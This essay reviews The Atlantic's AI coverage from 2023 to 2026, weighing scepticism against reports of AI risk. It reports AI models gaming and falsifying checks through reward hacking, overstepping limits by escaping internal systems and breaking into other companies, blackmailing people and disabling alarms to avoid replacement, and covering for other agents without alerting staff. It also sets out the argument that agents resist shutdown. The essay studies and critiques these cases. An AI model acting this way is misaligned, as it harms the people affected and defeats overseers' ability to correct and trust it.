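The same month, The Atlantic's *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun* described Americans as living in "parallel AI universes" divided by their experience of AI agents. Agents carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, whereas chatbots mainly answer questions. Some people knew AI through ChatGPT, Google's AI answers and junk on social media, while programmers used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to do months of work in an afternoon. The feature attributed the divide partly to cost and inconvenience. Agents usually required a subscription, and the writer ran Claude Code from the terminal, a text-only window that most people never open.

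*The Atlantic Declares* (2026), gu-log's blog summary of the feature, gives its main examples. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis, had finished weeks of work in hours and decided that writing code oneself was "no longer sensible" for most projects. Anthropic said AI wrote up to 90 percent of its code. But when a venture capitalist asked an agent to tidy his wife's desktop, it deleted 15 years of family photos. The writer blamed Silicon Valley for the public's confusion, because help with a spreadsheet sounded dull after so much talk of curing cancer and wiping out humanity.

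### How the doubts have held up

The forecasts about ability have held up poorly. Warzel had asked whether models would ever develop the creative ingenuity of human thought, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Software changed even sooner. By May 2026, The Atlantic was describing talk of a slowdown as belonging to 2024 and 2025. A month earlier, in *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem*, Wong (2026) had called the leading companies "AI superpowers" that could soon be able to launch major cyberattacks, whereas in October he had written of a "smaller improvement."

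*Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* had already warned against this mistake. Its author had previously seen only marginal progress since GPT-4, but retracted that view and argued that the progress had become hard for the public to see. The newer models spent more computing time on difficult problems, while everyday users kept using chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email may not notice that a model has become much better at mathematics. GPT-5's mixed reviews were therefore poor evidence of a plateau, as *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* argued at the time.

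Doubts about reliability have lasted longer. In a podcast recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) still counted the gap between tidy tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers were trying to measure it with experiments, including one in which an AI managed a real café. Later that year, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test in which researchers gave agents a physics simulator without telling them it might be faulty. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings. Older models failed even at their highest settings. So the best systems can now catch some errors that Marcus would have expected them to miss, but people who use weaker ones lack that protection.

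The financial doubts are harder to settle. In late 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cited MIT researchers who had found that 95 percent of companies got no return from their generative-AI pilot programmes. Within months, The Atlantic reported that agents had made the technology's economic value "very clear, very quickly" to many businesses. That answers the claim that companies had no use for AI, but it doesn't show that revenue will repay the cost of the data centres. A useful technology can still ruin its investors, as the internet did many shareholders in early internet companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still considering trillion-dollar flotations that autumn, so the crash had not come, though *When it all comes crashing down* had given no date for one.

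The evidence on jobs is mixed too. The Bulletin also cited the Yale Budget Lab, which found no discernible disruption to the US labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Atlantic's *America Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (February 2026) asked what would happen if years of change came in months. It cited the International Monetary Fund's projection that AI would affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, which includes jobs that AI makes easier. By May, companies such as Cisco were citing AI when they announced layoffs, but employers may prefer to blame AI because weak sales would reflect worse on them.

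Warzel's account of AI's social effects has held up best. He had cited a poll in which 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the spring of 2026, The Atlantic reported that nearly three-quarters of employed Americans expected it to reduce job opportunities and that 70 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. The fears these polls measure may be mistaken, but the polls are the right evidence for Warzel's claim, which was about how AI makes people feel.

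### Can AI be both useless and dangerous?

Critics of AI often call it both incompetent and harmful. *An armchair diagnosis of the chatbot moral panic* treats this as a contradiction. It is one for someone who says that chatbots can do nothing at all, but the milder doubts of Marcus and Warzel are consistent with harm, because present harms depend mostly on how many people use a system and how much they trust it. Warzel mentioned an FDA tool, meant to speed up drug approvals, that kept inventing studies. It was dangerous because it was unreliable and officials might rely on it anyway.

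Fear of superintelligence is different, because the feared outcome requires AI to become extremely capable. The risk is the probability that someone builds superintelligence, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. A worried reader might put these at 50 percent and 20 percent, which gives a 10 percent risk. A reader who agrees with the second figure but thinks the technology is stalling might put the first at 5 percent, which gives a 1 percent risk. That lower estimate is no reason to worry less about invented medical studies.

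Doubt about current methods is also less reassuring than it sounds. Marcus expected better methods to replace them, and an unreliable system could still kill many people if an army depended on it. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Marcus (2026) wrote in *America, and probably the world, stands on a precipice* that the outcome "may literally be life or death for all of us". The advances of 2026 are a reason to raise the first probability in the calculation. They are much weaker evidence about the second, which depends on how a superintelligent system would behave and whether people could control it.

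## Reporting that treated AI catastrophe as a real danger

Nobody can test whether people could control a superintelligent system, because none exists. The nearest evidence is how well companies control their current systems, and The Atlantic's writers collected more of it each year. Wong's 2023 essay on the extinction warnings had "Brilliant PR" in its headline, but by August 2026 an article by Wong was headlined "It May Be Time to Panic About AI".

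Some of the magazine's coverage took the danger seriously from the beginning. It published Gary Marcus's warning of "immense peril" two months before the extinction statement. That summer the magazine's podcast, *Radio Atlantic*, ran an episode titled *AI Won't Really Kill Us All, Will It?* The host, Hanna Rosin, asked Warzel and Adrienne LaFrance, the magazine's executive editor, how seriously to take the warnings and what else might be worth worrying about. LaFrance believed the technology was powerful. Her essay *The Coming Humanist Renaissance*, published the same summer, called for a cultural and philosophical movement to meet the rise of superintelligence. Within a few weeks, The Atlantic had published both the view that superintelligence was coming and the view that talk of it was largely a sales pitch.

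### How the warnings lost their audience

A year later, the people warning about AI seemed to have lost the public. In *AI Doomers Had Their Big Moment* (August 2024), by the staff writer Ross Andersen, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalled that in 2016 everyone who worked on AI safety, about 50 people, could have fitted on a school bus. By November 2023 she was on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman. The board said Altman had not been candid with it, but many people saw the firing as a move by the safety camp. When Altman returned within days and Toner left the board, they saw that as the camp's defeat.

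In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) offered some less dramatic reasons for the decline. The shock of ChatGPT wore off, and in 2024 chatbots were still advising people to glue cheese to their pizza. Technology executives also began to say that Chinese AI was a greater security threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for developing AI faster.

That last observation complicates the self-interest argument, though Wong didn't say so. If extinction warnings were such good advertising, the executives gave them up rather easily. Perhaps the warnings had already served their purpose, or had started to attract regulators. Either way, the executives seem to have found something that worked better for them.

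The past tense in Andersen's title was premature. Wong wrote in August 2025 that the people warning about AI might be "on the cusp of another resurgence", and by autumn 2026 senators were discussing extinction.

### Fatalism in 2025

Wong's 2025 feature opens with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who puts no money into a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told The Atlantic. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason, saying that by the time he could draw a pension, he expected a world in which "everything is fully automated", if people were still around.

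Going without a pension is expensive if the world survives, so it is decent evidence of sincerity, like Coxon's lost equity. Soares also told Wong that there was no time left for adequate technical safeguards, and that he now spent much more effort on raising awareness than on research. His book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Adam Becker later reviewed for the magazine, was due the following month. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies "still have no plan" for keeping control. His institute, which is an advocate on the issue, had given every leading laboratory a D or an F for its preparations against existential threats.

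Wong was amused and a little impressed by *AI 2027*, a scenario that several researchers published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes all-powerful by 2027, and in mid-2030 a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Wong called the document "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". He thought that, "substance aside", its data, appendices and footnotes made it harder to dismiss than a one-sentence statement. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it.

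Readers should be wary of how detail makes a story more convincing, because each added detail can only make the whole story less likely. If a scenario needs ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is about 11 percent. The scenario's defenders can fairly reply that it is one route among many and that the total risk includes all the others, but then the evidence for that risk has to come from outside the story.

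Wong found some evidence of danger. Models had become much better at mathematics and science, and assessments by AI laboratories and independent researchers suggested they could give more help to someone building a biological weapon. In simulated tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, models had deceived and blackmailed people. In one of Anthropic's simulations, an executive was trapped in a room with dangerous oxygen levels and temperatures, and models facing replacement often switched off the alarms. These tests are contrived, as Wong acknowledged, and models may behave differently in ordinary use.

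Much of the case in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* rests on harm to real people. Chatbots had seemed to drive some users into psychotic episodes and had given instructions for self-mutilation. Reuters had just reported that a Meta chatbot flirted with an elderly man and persuaded him to visit "her" in New York. He fell on the way and died three days later. Wong wrote that such products "have already, in a sense, gone rogue."

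"In a sense" is a large qualification there. A chatbot that flirts with a lonely man is a careless product, and a company could stop it without solving any deep problem about superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell linked these harms to the larger fear more convincingly when he told Wong that companies unable to prove relatively weak systems safe cannot expect far stronger ones to be safe. His argument shows that the companies release systems before they understand them, which matters to any estimate of the risk, though it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely.

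Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans to increase their precautions as their models became more capable, and they had studied model behaviour such as blackmail to reduce it. Soares thought this wholly inadequate and said that someone driving towards a cliff shouldn't be talking about seat belts.

Deborah Raji, whom Wong had also interviewed in 2023, still rejected the idea of self-improving models that somehow become conscious. She thought an AI model in a hospital or a federal agency was dangerous because of its shortcomings, but she now added that today's shortcomings could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow". Organisations that worried mainly about extinction had started work on automation, privacy and deepfakes. The two camps were still far apart on superintelligence, but their concerns had begun to overlap, which is roughly the opposite of what the distraction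 argument predicted.

Wong's conclusion was more cautious than the headline. He said the greatest reason to take these people seriously was that "a tiny number of individuals" were shaping a powerful technology with very little public oversight. He explicitly did not base this on all-powerful AI having become more likely. This is a good argument for regulating AI companies, but it barely addresses Soares and Hendrycks's forecast, and a reader could accept it and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

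He held back because GPT-5, released that month, couldn't reliably count the letter B in "blueberry", and because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told him they now expected superintelligence later than they had before. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, others in their camp found the disappointment over GPT-5 more distracting than illuminating and feared, correctly, that Washington would overreact to it.

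### "It May Be Time to Panic About AI"

The essay that moved furthest from the magazine's early scepticism appeared on 12 August 2026, according to the WNYC radio programme *When AI Models Go Rogue*. Wong discussed the essay on the programme five days later. Beres was due back from leave in July, but that doesn't show that he edited the essay.

During routine tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI got out of the companies' internal systems. All but Moonshot AI's then broke into other companies' computers before anyone noticed. *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* (Wong, 2026) traces the trouble to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first "reasoning model", a type of model built for long and difficult problems.

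Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning. They give a model a problem, reward it if the result passes a check, and repeat this over thousands or millions of tasks, which makes whatever earned the reward more common. But the check usually covers only the result. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem properly and a 20 percent chance of finding a trick that fools the check. The trick will earn the reward twenty times as often, so training will strengthen it more. If the problem is impossible, only a trick can earn the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, models that had to write efficient software sometimes altered the test to always give them a perfect score.

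Wong describes the result as a "mercenary tendency" to reach a solution by any means. He adds that researchers can't simply write in a rule against breaking into other companies, and they can't watch every practice run. He says more than once that a model doesn't have to be conscious or resent anybody to behave this way.

The models' tendency to cheat was mostly a nuisance while they were weak. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Wong that they were now capable enough that the lack of reliable control mattered. A model might quietly alter the results of a clinical trial to win approval for a drug, or take money from a bank account to pay for something it needed. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said that developers must not make "a single mistake" as the agents got stronger. That standard is hard to meet because OpenAI and Anthropic each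 run many thousands of these exercises. If each of 5,000 runs had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious damage, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 39 percent.

Oversight gets harder when agents work in groups. Products such as Claude Code can now divide a job among dozens or hundreds of subagents, and Hausenloy said that developers train the subagents to help the whole group succeed. People can't read everything that so many agents do, so companies use other AI models to watch them. OpenAI's review of what had gone wrong covered more than 7 billion agent actions and needed a lot of AI computing. When METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated independently, they also had to rely heavily on AI agents to review the records.

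The argument then becomes more speculative. Alexander Meinke, the head of research at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggested that training agents for long-term group goals might lead them to "care" about what other models achieve. Some of OpenAI's agents had helped others without improving their own scores, and none had alerted the staff in the months this went on. If Meinke is right, AI monitors might cover for the models they are supposed to watch. Wong imagines a researcher asking OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to help reduce reward hacking, and Codex quietly doing the work badly because success would deprive future models of rewards.

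Meinke also argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since an agent trying to make a billion dollars, for example, can't succeed if it is switched off. Stephen Omohundro made much the same argument in 2008. It was theoretical then, and Wong's essay doesn't show a model resisting shutdown for this reason. Wong calls the idea that a group of agents could effectively undermine human instructions "speculation", though "far more grounded" than it had been six months earlier.

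That seems about right, since the break-ins happened and reward hacking is a good explanation of why models would attempt them. The claim about caring is much less secure. Agents trained in teams may help other agents out of habit, without caring what happens to later models. None of them raised the alarm, but that means little unless their training had taught them to. Still, an agent with that habit would be a poor monitor. When Wong asked about OpenAI's models, Meinke said that developers ought to be able to rule out that an AI was plotting to take over during training, but that "the actual answer is: I don't know. Nobody checked."

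### The experts and the advertisement

Wong conceded that the incidents also advertised the products. OpenAI expected to sell shares to the public soon, and investors might like a boundlessly self-improving technology. He wrote that the industry's doomsday prophecies had been "both sincere and cynical". The essay discloses OpenAI's licensing agreement with The Atlantic. OpenAI answered his questions only by pointing to a video of a conference talk by its researchers, one of whom said that teams were "dropping everything" to improve security.

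But these incidents are harder to explain as marketing than a one-sentence statement about extinction. Breaking into another company exposes a firm to lawsuits and investigations, and the victim could give its own account. *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* quotes the response of Hugging Face, the website for AI developers that OpenAI's models had attacked: "Autonomous, AI-driven offensive tooling is no longer theoretical." Readers still had to rely on OpenAI for much of what had happened inside its systems, and Wong warned that AI companies had almost total control of the story.

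Wong calls the people he interviewed independent experts. They are independent in that the AI laboratories don't employ them, but they were not a random sample. Aguirre's institute published the pause letter, Hausenloy's centre published the extinction statement, and Apollo has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The fourth, Alex Stamos, is a former head of security at Facebook who now runs security at Corridor, an AI coding company. The article doesn't include Raji or anyone else who doubts that today's training methods lead to a loss of control. Such a person might have asked whether the incidents showed anything worse than bad security at companies in a hurry.

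Stamos himself expected criminals and intelligence agencies to be using groups of AI agents for advanced attacks "in a matter of months", and he pointed out that nobody would switch those agents off. Defenders would be unable to find and fix every weakness in time. His warning did not depend on any theory of what models care about. The danger he described is the most immediate in the essay and the easiest to check, because he said when to expect it.

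None of the essay's examples is an existential risk. In the worst of them, a group of agents takes over a data centre and uses it to spread misinformation, steal corporate secrets and trade shares. People could recover from such a disaster. The word "panic" comes from the headline, while the text says that it is "past time to start worrying." Wong does not say what governments should do. A month later, Futrelle (2026) was blunter in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation. Its subheading included the advice to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

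### Blaming the machine or its makers

On 25 July 2026, less than three weeks before Wong's essay, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "in the singularity" and that it would be "awesome for the world". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and people can no longer predict or direct it. Wong and Warzel used the word to criticize the industry in *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which begins with the agents that attacked Hugging Face and ends with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us."

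Wong and Warzel describe a loss of control that has little to do with escaped software. Students hand in papers that AI wrote, and teachers return feedback that AI wrote. Politicians use synthetic versions of their own voices. The US economy has come to depend on spending on AI, and towns find themselves next to enormous data centres they never asked for. Wong and Warzel blame the people who set the incentives, supplied the money and neglected the safeguards. Warzel took a similar view in 2025, when he thought that merely "good enough" AI could do a great deal of damage.

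The two writers are right about responsibility, but knowing who is to blame doesn't make the danger less real. If engineers build a bad dam, the flood is their fault, but it is still dangerous. Putting homework and rogue agents under one heading is also unhelpful, because the remedies have almost nothing in common. A school can change how it sets exams, while keeping thousands of agents inside a test environment is a technical problem that the richest companies in the field have failed to solve.

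Warzel has also wondered why people find AI so hard to discuss sensibly. In a conversation with the broadcaster Chris Hayes, he complained that some sceptics ignore AI and wait for it to pass. Hayes blamed an attention economy in which the boldest claims get the most notice. Magazine headlines, including the one about panic, are subject to the same pressure.

### What changed Wong's mind

In 2023 Wong judged the danger by the chatbots on sale and saw nothing in them that suggested the end of civilisation. Two years later he had evidence from staged tests and cases of harmed users, and he took the warnings more seriously without accepting the forecast. In February 2026 he still called AGI "squishy". The break-ins changed the tone because they happened to real companies and the developers had missed them. Simulations can't provide that kind of evidence, which bears directly on whether people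 can control what they build.

His sources changed along with his conclusions. The 2023 essay drew mostly on critics of the industry, while the 2025 feature drew on both critics and people who feared extinction. By August 2026 his outside sources came mainly from organisations that exist to reduce AI risk. Over the same period, the self-interest argument went from being the subject of an essay to a single cautionary paragraph.

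His opinion of the companies hardly changed. In 2025 he said they were "barreling ahead", and in 2026 he said they had "barreled ahead" before understanding what they were building. He has never endorsed Soares's expectation that everyone will die, and his argument has never depended on machines being conscious. His concern throughout was that a few firms were releasing powerful products and nobody could stop them.

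It was reasonable for Beres to change his mind when the products changed, but he has been less forthcoming about the people who predicted the problems. In 2025 he wrote that talk of extinction had "struck many as a convenient way to distract" from existing problems, without mentioning that he had made that argument himself. In the 2026 essay he calls the models' misbehaviour "predictable". Some people did predict it, including some whose warnings he had treated as publicity. Dario Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that listed reward hacking among the problems researchers needed to solve.
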